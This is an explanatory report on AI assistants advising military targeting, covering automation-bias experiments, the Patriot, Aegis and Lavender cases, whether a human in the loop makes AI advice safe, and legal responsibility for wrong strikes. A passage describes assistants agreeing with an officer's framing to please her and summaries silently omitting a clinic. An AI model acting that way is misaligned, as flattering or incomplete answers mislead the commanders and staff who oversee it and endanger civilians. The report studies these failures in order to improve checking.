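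Shoker and Dorsey cite a reported average of 300 civilian deaths a day for the opening campaign in Iraq in 2003, while the 1,700 deaths in 40 days in Iran average about 42 a day. This difference does not show that AI reduced civilian deaths, because the two wars differed in their ground fighting, weapons, targets and much else, and the figures may come from different counting methods. For the same reasons, the comparison does not show that AI is to blame for the total in Iran.

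No published study compares similar strikes planned with and without an assistant. The Pentagon has the records needed for one. Until it or an outside body publishes such a study, the claim that assistants make strikes more precise remains a plausible hypothesis. Shoker and Dorsey reasonably put the burden of proof on the states that use these systems, since those states have the data and a legal duty to take precautions.

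### Testing the whole system

Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey describe a gap between how developers test models and how armed forces use them. AI companies largely set their own safety standards, and the tests they use to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover military decision support or international law. State laws do not cover these areas either, because they concentrate on catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

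The 2026 tests by Anthropic and Vals AI fill only a small part of the gap, because neither measured whether an officer can rely on a model's advice.

Shoker and Dorsey argue that the thing to test is the whole arrangement: the model, the data around it, the interface, the staff, the command structure and the speed at which answers become decisions. Simple arithmetic supports them. Let *e* be the share of an assistant's answers that contain a serious error, and *d* the share of those errors that staff catch. The share of answers that mislead the commander is then

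*e* × (1 − *d*).

A more accurate assistant can mislead a commander more often if staff catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose an assistant makes a serious error in 5 percent of its answers and staff catch 80 percent of those errors. One answer in 100 then misleads the commander. A model with a 3 percent error rate would do better on a benchmark that tests the model alone, but if staff trust it more and catch only 40 percent of its errors, 1.8 answers in 100 mislead the commander.

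A test of the whole system could use the officer's own task. The organizers would prepare several sets of forty reports about places where they know the truth, and plant problems in them: a sighting with no date, a launcher that has moved, a clinic mentioned only once, two reports that contradict each other. Some teams would work with the assistant and some without. Each group would work under both a two-hour and a ten-minute deadline, using the screens and approval steps they would use in an operation.

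The organizers could then measure:

- how many planted errors reach the list that the commander approves
- how many important sites the teams leave out
- how far their estimates of civilians present are from the true numbers
- how often staff open the original reports before accepting a ranking
- how much the ranking changes when someone repeats or rewords the question
- how each result changes under the shorter deadline

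The teams without an assistant matter as much as the others because people also overlook clinics and trust old files, so an assistant could make errors and still improve the result. If the assistant helps when teams have two hours but does harm when they have ten minutes, a commander could learn when to switch it off from separate results for each time limit, but not from an average score.

Staff who know they are in such a test may check more carefully than they would in the third week of a war. Results from one region may not apply to another. The Pentagon would have reasons to keep the scenarios secret, but it could still publish the error rates. The test would need repeating whenever the model or its data changed. Hegseth's 30-day goal for fielding new models leaves little time to recruit teams and build scenarios, so the military would need to have these ready in advance.

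The number of trials matters too. Even if teams processed 300 targets without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. A 1 percent rate would mean about 130 serious errors across the 13,000 targets of the Iran campaign.

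## How far people check an assistant's advice

An assistant's mistake reaches a commander only if the people in between fail to catch it. Either the officer or the analyst who builds the target file could catch an outdated sighting by opening the original report. Experiments differ surprisingly in how often people catch such mistakes.

### What automation bias is

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine did not flag. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines it as relying on a decision aid more than its reliability justifies. A quick approval is therefore not proof of bias, because it may be reasonable if the assistant is nearly always right about that kind of question.

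The bias leads to two kinds of error:

- **Commission:** A person acts on a wrong output. The assistant lists a radar that left the site last month, and the officer passes it on.
- **Omission:** A person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The assistant's summary leaves out the clinic below the communications post, and nobody looks for one.

Justified trust can look like unjustified trust to an observer. Suppose the officer has tested the assistant on 100 old sets of reports from the same region, and it ranked the sites well for 98 of them. If she accepts its next ranking after a brief look and that ranking is wrong, she was unlucky. Without such a test, she seldom has the data to know how much trust is justified. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) notes that research has focused more on how people come to trust algorithms than on whether a particular recommendation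 deserves that trust.

Anchoring is the tendency of a first number to draw later estimates toward it, whoever supplied it. Suppose the assistant estimates that 10 civilians are in a building. The officer distrusts the figure and raises it to 15, but she would have said 40 if she had started from the floor plan. The assistant's number lowered her estimate even though she didn't defer to it. An experimenter can separate anchoring from automation bias by telling some participants that the number came from a computer and others that it came from an equally reliable person. If the number influences estimates more when it is attributed to the computer, the difference is automation bias.

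The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. According to Medical Economics, roughly 75 percent of studies on the topic have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. If an assistant correctly warns that a building may contain a clinic and the officer dismisses the warning as a chatbot's mistake, the strike may go ahead and kill people inside.

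| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct use | Algorithm aversion, if there was good reason to trust it |
| **The advice is wrong** | Error of commission | Caught error |

A fair experiment has to include both right and wrong advice, because someone who rejects all of it catches every error but gets no benefit from the assistant.

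### The aircraft experiments

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the wings and tail, and practiced five times with feedback. In each of ten test rounds, they then had 7 or 10 seconds to classify an aircraft whose features were partly or entirely hidden.

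After each answer, most participants received advice and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was correct. In some rounds, participants got no advice.

People's background in AI affected how often they switched answers after advice from the algorithm. The estimated rate was 20 percent for those with the least knowledge, familiarity and experience, 25 percent for those with a moderate background, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Participants who had failed every practice round of the task also switched more often after AI advice, more than 25 percent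 of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect practice scores.

If the pattern holds for military staff, a short introductory course could make some of them trust an assistant too much. But the study compared different people at one time instead of following the same people through training, so it cannot show that a course would have this effect.

The switching rates are also an imperfect measure of automation bias, because they include switches to right answers as well as wrong ones, and rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer and there was little reason to switch. The participants were members of the public looking at pictures, and their adviser gave one-word answers and could not hold a conversation.

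#### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against the picture.

| Result in rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
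|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, estimated share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right, share of all rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They were also better at recognizing aircraft, getting 77 percent right in practice against the public's 52 percent, but the gap in following wrong advice remained when the researchers accounted for practice scores.

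Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion, which probably overstates it. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions included AI advice, which would give about 524 rounds with advice. The researchers counted 516, so they seem to have included nearly all of them. In many of these rounds, correct advice would have matched the cadet's first answer, so the cadet would have had no reason to switch.

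The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. Trusting well-tested advisers more is generally sensible, but it could not help the cadets here because the researchers had made those advisers wrong about as often as the others.

Both experiments probably underestimate how much people would defer in an office, because everyone had to answer before seeing the advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes deciding first as a way to reduce over-reliance. The officer with forty reports instead asks the assistant for a ranking before she has one of her own. The experiments also could not measure errors of omission, and cadets who volunteer for a 12-minute survey may not behave like targeting officers in the third week of a war.

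### Israeli soldiers and strike recommendations

The study closest to real targeting work is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

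Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He reports no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

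The result is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to a computer, but weaker evidence that they would catch its mistakes. Approving fewer AI-recommended strikes helps only if soldiers reject bad recommendations more often than good ones, and a soldier who distrusts every recommendation equally won't do that. Similarly, more approvals after an explanation could reflect better judgment or misplaced confidence. People may also be more careful when they know researchers are watching.

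### Experts who received wrong advice

Medical experiments have found much more deference. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

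| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings otherwise | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The researchers simulated the AI and chose its error rate of 12 in 40, so the study measures how people respond to advice presented as coming from an AI, not how a real product performs. It still shows that expertise in a task does not prevent people from following bad advice about it.

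The studies' different designs may partly explain the contrast with the cadets. The cadets committed to an answer first and saw features that settled the question, whereas a mammogram is open to interpretation. Ranking radar sites is more like reading a mammogram, because no picture shows the correct order.

Studies with language models also find that bad advice can cancel out the benefits of good advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that suggested diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Much of that gain disappeared when the model's answers were biased, and adding the model's reasoning did not restore it. Good advice can also go unused. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly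 improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model performed well by itself.

None of these experiments tested working targeting staff using a language model. The soldiers and cadets used other kinds of decision aid, and the experts who used language models were physicians. Research on open-source intelligence has a similar gap. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls verification the most important stage for reliability and the least explored in the research it reviewed. Only one of the papers it reviewed directly measured hallucination in a system built for open-source intelligence.

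#### Explanations, confidence labels and training

Explanations, the most popular remedy for over-reliance, do not reliably reduce it. *Trusting the Tool* reports earlier findings that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. "This site ranks first because it covers the strait" is a poor explanation for the officer because checking it takes almost as much work as making the ranking. She could check a quotation from report 17, given with its date and a link, in seconds.

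*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a language-model assistant whose explanations gave users reasons to doubt its answer when their trust was high and reasons to accept it when their trust was low. Over-reliance among high-trust users was still common at 42.4 percent, but lower than the 56.4 percent with the ordinary assistant. Under-reliance among low-trust users was 44.4 percent, compared with 65.1 percent with the ordinary assistant. Each group had only 30 people and the model was small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

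Confidence labels are less well tested with language models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a registered trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences, was due to start in January 2026 with 50 participants. Its design shows physicians the model's baseline accuracy and a color-coded confidence signal for each case. Such a label can help only if the model's confidence is lower when it is wrong, and a high-confidence label on a false statement could make people more likely to trust it.

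Training may help, and the cadets' results are consistent with that. But West Point students differ from other young people in many ways besides their lessons on AI, and the researchers say they cannot prove that training caused the difference.

There is better evidence for making people decide before they see the advice. The officer could write down her own three most important sites, then compare them with the assistant's eight and investigate the differences. This takes time, and people dislike it. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants gave the worst ratings to the most effective designs of this type. A commander who chooses software by asking staff what they like may therefore choose the version with which they catch fewer mistakes.

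### Patriot and Aegis

Armed forces' orders and training also influence how much people defer to a system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two similar American air-defense systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, which the services used very differently. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar, help identify them, and can launch missiles without human input if their operators choose that mode.

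| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual approach | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several sailors work on identifying a contact, even in an autonomous mode |
| Training | Critics said it stressed rote drills over judgment | Manuals warned that identification equipment might fail |
| Fatal error | Misidentified friendly aircraft in 2003 | Shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 |
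| What the system got right or wrong | It misclassified the aircraft | It correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft |
| What the people did | In some incidents, an operator confirmed the wrong identification | The crew reported a descending military aircraft |

The Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of which killed three people in total. The system had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, and operators had learned to react quickly and trust it. In some of the incidents it was in a semi-automatic mode that required a person to approve the launch, and someone approved it. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found a series of human and technical failures, including displays and procedures that did not suit the mission.

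The Navy's greater reliance on people did not prevent disaster either. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and its crew had warnings of a possible attack. The ship's Aegis combat system had the correct information on the airliner, but the crew misread or disregarded it.

The comparison shows that both over-reliance and under-reliance can kill people when a human is in the loop. It does not show which service had the better policy, because the systems faced different threats and a few disasters are little evidence of how often either approach prevented one. Patriot crews also had reason to favor speed, since a ballistic missile leaves very little time for discussion. Staff who rank fixed radar sites three weeks before a strike are not under that time pressure.

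### What is different about an assistant

A Patriot display showed an operator a symbol for an aircraft, whereas an assistant writes paragraphs, answers follow-up questions, and can turn its conclusions into a standard intelligence report. These features make the assistant more useful but may also make its errors harder to catch.

People often judge a colleague's competence partly by how clearly the colleague writes, but clear writing from a language model is weak evidence that its claims are true. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make a model's advice seem more credible. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it identified had not directly tested whether fluency increases automation bias. Probasco and colleagues write that a conversational interface encourages operators to think of the software as something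 like a human companion.

**Agreement with the user.** Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. An officer who asks, "Why is site four the key to their air defenses?" may get four good reasons, even if the reports point to site six. She may then feel she has checked her view. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* cites a related finding that people gave inaccurate AI estimates more weight when the estimates matched their own initial errors. Asking for the best case against site four would be a better test, though the answer would still need checking.

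A summary of forty reports leaves out most of what they contain. An officer reading it can check the sentences she sees, but she won't know if it omits a clinic mentioned in report 38. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the recommended one. When software narrows the options beforehand, the commander never sees the alternatives. That can still lead to an error of omission as defined here, but telling commanders to be more skeptical of the recommendation will not fix it.

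A map interface makes some of these errors easier to catch because the analyst can check the evidence instead of a description of it. An analyst who clicks on a site can look at the image, read its date, and see whether a playground is next to the supposed barracks. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to outputs that are harder to verify independently.

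In an Australian experiment described in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had participants decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labeled objects. The labels had no significant effect on their choices in straightforward scenes, where people were confident in what they saw.

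But maps do not guarantee careful checking. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even experts on knowledge graphs (diagrams of linked facts) could over-trust a language model's wrong answers when these came with helpful-looking visuals. A map can also display a seven-year-old label as neatly as a new one, which seems to be roughly what happened with the school in Minab. The officer would probably be best served by an assistant that suggests sites and a map on which she must open the dated evidence for each site before passing it on.

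### The Lavender approvals

The best-known claim about careless checking concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. According to *AI at War*, by the Canadian think tank CIGI, Lavender analyzes people's behavior and social networks and assigns each person a level of suspicion. It is not a chatbot. *AI at War* cites an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, which reported that the system marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war. Staff often approved a target in under 20 seconds, despite a reported error rate of 10 percent.

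At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 people would take one person about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks of full-time work. If 10 percent of the entries were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Twenty seconds is enough to confirm a name or a single attribute, but it seems too short to weigh the evidence that a person belongs to an armed group.

The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement to The Guardian in April 2024. It denied using an AI system to identify terrorists and described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the military's own rules. An article in JUSTICE, a journal of Jewish lawyers and jurists, likewise states that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force, though it lists automation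 bias as a challenge of these systems.

Kahn and colleagues, in their paper on the cadets, also think the reports that decisions were made within seconds were probably wrong. They cite later reporting by the Washington Post and attribute Lavender's use to the level of confidence Israeli commanders chose to accept. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without records of the reviews.

If commanders did set a low bar, automation bias was only part of the problem. An analyst who spends 20 seconds on a target because a superior has ordered quick approvals may already have serious doubts about the system. Training that analyst to be more skeptical would achieve little unless the orders also changed.

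### From missed errors to wrong targets

The earlier formula for misleading answers also applies to targets. The number of wrong targets that staff approve equals the number of targets they review, times the error rate, times the share of errors they miss.

Suppose an assistant helps produce 1,000 targets a day and 2 percent of them are wrong. These figures do not come from any real campaign.

| Share of errors caught | Wrong targets proposed | Wrong targets caught | Wrong targets approved |
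|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 12 |

With the same assistant, weaker checking triples the number of wrong targets approved each day. An assistant would need an error rate of about 0.7 percent to offset that increase.

Checking might weaken partly because only one target in 50 is wrong, so most careful checks find nothing. Suppose the better reviewers, who catch 80 percent of errors, also mistakenly reject 5 percent of the 980 correct targets. They would reject 65 targets a day, 49 of them correct. A commander who hears that three out of four objections are mistaken might press the staff to object less, even though the objections stop 16 wrong strikes a day.

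A second reviewer helps most if they use different evidence from the first. If two reviewers each catch 80 percent of errors independently, fewer than one wrong target a day gets past both. But if both read the same summary and it leaves out the clinic, the second may catch nothing that the first missed.

The calculation covers only wrong targets that reach the reviewers. It does not count harm from a warning the assistant left out of a file on an otherwise lawful target, or from an important site the assistant never listed.

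### Does a human in the loop make the advice safe?

Officials often defend AI advice by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Their argument is rarely spelled out, but a complete version would go like this:

1. A person approves every strike before it happens.
2. That person can see the facts needed to judge the advice.
3. That person has enough time and attention to examine them.
4. That person judges the advice on its merits and does not simply defer to it.
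5. If that person has doubts, the strike stops until someone resolves them.
6. Therefore, the assistant's errors do not reach a strike, and its advice is safe.

A person probably approves nearly every strike that assistants currently influence, and Adm. Cooper has said that humans will always make the final decision. But a person can approve a strike without checking the advice behind it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that decision-support systems have escaped scrutiny because policymakers wrongly presume that human control is intact.

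Checking an assistant's advice assumes that the person can see the relevant facts, and often they can't. The 2019 note about the Minab site apparently never reached those who approved the strike, and the people planning to board the Chinese ship did not at first know about the chatbot. Both failures came before the final decision, so even a perfectly attentive commander might not have noticed them.

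A legal judgment can depend on a detail as small as the date of one photograph. This is a problem for supporters' hope that AI will free people from routine detail. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the ideal, in which people leave technical and tactical details to the system and spend more time on matters such as compliance with the law.

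Whether a person has enough time and attention to check an assistant's advice depends on the operation. A staff that plans an attack for weeks can examine each site, while one that must approve hundreds of targets a day may not be able to. Extra time helps only partly, because people are bad at watching a system that is usually right. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* argues that it is unrealistic to expect someone to watch a machine passively for hours and then suddenly spot its failure and take over. Reviewing target files is more active, but a long run of correct files could similarly make a reviewer less likely to notice an error.

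The evidence is mixed on whether people simply defer to an assistant, so it would be wrong to assume either that staff will approve everything it suggests or that they won't. The Israeli soldiers were more reluctant to approve strikes based on a system's information than on a human's, and the cadets rarely switched to a wrong answer, but the radiologists usually followed wrong suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

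No experiment described here tested whether doubts would stop a strike, because participants faced no angry commander and no delay to an operation. The ship case is encouraging, since officials looked into the report and called off the boarding. The Patriot case is less encouraging because, although operators could withhold fire, their doctrine and training favored quick engagement. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue in the cadet study that an organization is at fault if it instructs staff, through its procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, even if no individual is biased.

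The conclusion can be false even if each of these conditions is mostly true. Suppose a person approves every strike, and each of the other four conditions holds in 90 percent of the cases where the earlier ones hold. People would then stop about 66 percent of the errors, and about seven of the 20 wrong targets in the illustration would get through every day.

The best defense of using assistants this way is that commanders have always relied on summaries by human analysts, who also make mistakes and leave things out. A fair standard therefore cannot be zero errors. But a commander can ask an analyst what she left out and why, and she may remember. An assistant's answer to the same question is newly generated text, which may not match how it produced the summary. An assistant can also produce far more recommendations than a team of analysts, while the number of people available to check them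 stays the same.

The argument does support the weaker claim that human review reduces the number of wrong strikes by an amount that depends on how staff do it. The Pentagon could estimate that amount by using its own systems to record how long reviewers spend on each target, which original sources they open, and how many targets they reject. If reviewers approved all 1,000 targets on a day when about 20 were likely to be wrong, their review would not be working as a check.

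## Who is responsible when advice contributes to a death

When an investigation traces a wrong strike to a reviewer who approved the target after a brief look, that reviewer is seldom the only person who could have prevented it. Suppose a contractor builds a targeting platform around a commercial language model, and an analyst uses it to summarize forty reports about an old military communications building. The summary omits a line in report 38 stating that the building is now a clinic. The analyst builds a target file from the summary, a commander approves the strike, and a missile kills eleven patients and staff.

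In this invented case, everyone believed the target was military and a person made every decision, but it is still hard to say who should be held responsible for the deaths.

### The original responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person or organization can fairly, or in practice, be held to account. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He started from the traditional view that people are responsible for a machine's behavior only if they can know how it will behave and can control it. The maker of an ordinary elevator meets that condition, but a machine that learns from experience can change its own behavior after it leaves the factory, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face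 harms for which nobody is responsible.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and considered three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose wrongly. The commander did not control its choice, and punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be accountable for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

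Critics can reply that a commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon accepts the risk, as an artillery officer does with shells that sometimes fall short. Sparrow considered this reply and thought that holding the commander responsible became less fair the more the weapon made its own choices.

### Three gaps when a person approves the strike

Neither argument fits the clinic case directly, because the software did not choose to attack anything. The commander fully controlled the decision to strike but lacked a relevant fact. Ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for it. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith calls the earlier failure that leaves someone ignorant a "benighting act". Here that could be the analyst's decision not to open the reports, or the commander's decision to allow two hours for forty reports.

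The difficulty with an assistant is therefore mostly in deciding who should have known. It can take three forms, each needing a different remedy.

- **No-fault gap:** Nobody did anything wrong. The military had tested the summaries and found omissions very rare, the analyst checked a sensible sample of the originals, and the missing line was not in the sample.
- **Shared-fault gap:** Many people were slightly careless, and no single lapse seems serious enough to punish.
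- **Proof gap:** Someone may have been badly at fault, but the platform did not save the summary, so nobody can show what the analyst saw.

The shared-fault gap is partly arithmetic. Suppose four people could each have caught the missing line, and each check has an independent 50 percent chance of success. If all four do their checks, the error gets through about 6 percent of the time. If one person skips the check, the figure rises to 12.5 percent, so each of the four can say that a single lapse adds only about 6 percentage points. If all four skip their checks, the error always gets through, which is an increase of about 94 points, although the four lapses judged separately add up to only 25.

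This gap in responsibility existed before chatbots. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after operators mistook an aid worker for a militant. The Air Force's inspector general blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of law, and the Pentagon punished nobody. An assistant adds more places where such a lapse can happen, including at two companies that never see the target.

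### The clinic case, party by party

The table gives the most relevant legal test for each party, mostly under international and US law. Other countries' courts may apply different rules.

| Party | Legal test | Knowledge required | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state | Did its forces do everything feasible to verify the target? | No guilty individual is necessary | Few courts can hear the claim |
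| The commander | Did the commander intentionally attack civilians, or fail to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes? | Intent or, for some courts, recklessness; for subordinates' crimes, "knew or should have known" | An honest belief that the building was military |
| The analyst | Did the analyst neglect a duty? | Knew, or reasonably should have known, of the duty | No clear rule about opening the original reports |
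| The platform contractor | Did it fail to take reasonable care? | Should have foreseen the harm | The defense that the military made the decision, and secrecy |
| The model's maker | Did it sell a defective product, fail to warn, or aid a crime? | Foreseeable harm; for aiding, knowledge or purpose | Distance from the strike, which it cannot see |

#### The state

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so the families would not have to find a guilty individual. They would have a strong case in principle, because the line about the clinic was in reports the analyst already had, and reading forty reports before a planned strike is feasible. The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out the duty to verify targets, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

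Finding a court that will hear a claim is much harder. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for some kinds of negligence, but it excludes claims arising from wartime combat or in foreign countries. US judges also tend to treat targeting as a political question for the other branches. In 1998, US cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that the US government linked to Osama bin Laden. The owners denied any link and sued, and in 2010 the D.C. Circuit refused to decide whether the government had been wrong. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented. The United States sometimes pays families condolence money without admitting fault.

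#### The commander

A commander who intentionally attacks civilians commits a war crime. Some tribunals have also accepted recklessness, which means going ahead despite a known and serious risk. The commander in the clinic case knew of no such risk. In October 2015, a US gunship destroyed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges. Its investigators concluded that those involved had not known they were attacking a hospital.

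Command responsibility is a separate rule that covers crimes by subordinates. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, it applies if the commander knew or "should have known" about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps. The United States has not joined that court. The rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and an analyst who trusted a bad summary probably did not.

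Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, use the same phrase differently, to judge whether an attack was lawful. They argue that the commanders in the Minab school strike should have known of the risk because analysts had raised doubts years earlier. That argument is strong against the United States but weaker against any one commander, since the analysts' note never reached the people who approved the strike. It would be stronger against commanders who knew that the database was generally out of date. A former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst said in a documentary that colleagues repeatedly warned senior staff about records nobody had reviewed for years, despite a rule to recheck developed targets every three to five years. His account is one person's allegation, but investigators could check it against the agency's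 emails.

Woodcock and Dorsey also worry that the standard will drift, because approving targets within minutes may start to seem reasonable if every headquarters does it. Courts do not have to accept this. In the 1932 American case *The T.J. Hooper*, tug owners argued that few of their competitors carried working radios to receive storm warnings. The judges held them liable anyway, because a whole industry can be careless. A military court could treat common shortcuts the same way, although in practice judges give commanders much more discretion than they give tug owners.

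#### The analyst

US military law punishes dereliction of duty, which can be deliberate or negligent. A prosecutor would have to show that the analyst had a duty to open the original reports and knew, or reasonably should have known, of that duty. A written rule that analysts must read the source for every protected site would make both easy to show. Without one, the analyst can point out that the platform offered a summary button, that everybody used it, and that the defense secretary had told the whole department to use AI daily.

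Prosecuting the analyst could also be unfair, because the analyst is simply the easiest person to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a failure of the whole system, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

#### The platform contractor

The U.S. Supreme Court changed the contractor's legal position on April 22 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Fluor, a military contractor, was responsible for supervising an Afghan worker at Bagram Airfield who turned out to be a Taliban operative. In 2016 he killed five people with a bomb he had built on the base. An Army investigation mainly blamed Fluor's poor supervision. A lower court had dismissed an injured soldier's negligence suit against Fluor, holding that federal law blocks such claims when they arise from combat activities under military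 command. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three, because the military had neither ordered nor authorized what Fluor did.

The ruling draws on an older case, *Boyle*, about a Marine helicopter with an escape hatch that opened outward, as the government's contract required. Under *Boyle*, a supplier has a defense against a claim about a faulty design if three conditions hold:

1. The government approved precise specifications.
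2. The equipment met them.
3. The supplier warned the government about the dangers.

If the Pentagon had ordered summaries of no more than 200 words, and the contractor had warned that important lines would be left out, the contractor would have a good defense, but a weaker one if it had picked the length itself. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated that the defense generally does not protect a "stock model". A general-purpose assistant closely resembles a stock model, so a company that sells the Pentagon its ordinary product may have less protection than one that builds to detailed military specifications.

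The families would still face a serious difficulty that the soldier did not. The Court left open the possibility of blocking suits over decisions that were really the military's own. In the soldier's case, the lower court found that it could judge Fluor without judging any military decision. The clinic contractor would argue that the analyst should have opened report 38 and that the commander should have asked for fresh imagery, and it would be hard for a jury to decide the case without judging those military decisions. The government could also invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps sensitive evidence out of court and can end a case if neither side can argue it without that evidence.

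#### The model's maker

The families could claim that the model was defective, or that its maker failed to warn about omissions. They would have to show that the model, and not the contractor's software around it, omitted the line. That could be difficult, because the platform's document search may never have passed report 38 to the model.

Aiding a crime is a more serious accusation. International tribunals have generally required that the helper knew about the crime and contributed substantially to it. The Rome Statute is stricter and requires that the helper acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. In 1946, a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm supplied Zyklon B gas to Auschwitz, because it found that he knew the SS was using it to kill people. In the clinic case, the helper had no such knowledge. There was also no war crime to aid if the commander honestly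 and reasonably believed that the target was military.

Recent US rulings have made civil suits for aiding and abetting harder still. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by the Islamic State group sued social media companies because the group had used their platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously held that liability required something close to conscious participation in the attack. In 2025, it rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided traffickers by continuing to supply suspicious dealers.

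The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) is closest to the clinic case. The plaintiffs alleged that Cisco had developed surveillance technology that China used to identify and catch people it persecuted for their religion. They relied partly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that foreigners have used to sue over violations of international law. On June 23, the justices ruled six to three that courts may not create new kinds of claims under that statute, according to FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims*. They also held, eight to one, that a second law, the Torture Victim Protection Act, does not allow suits for aiding and abetting. That law covers abuses under a foreign state's authority, so it would not have helped victims of a US strike anyway.

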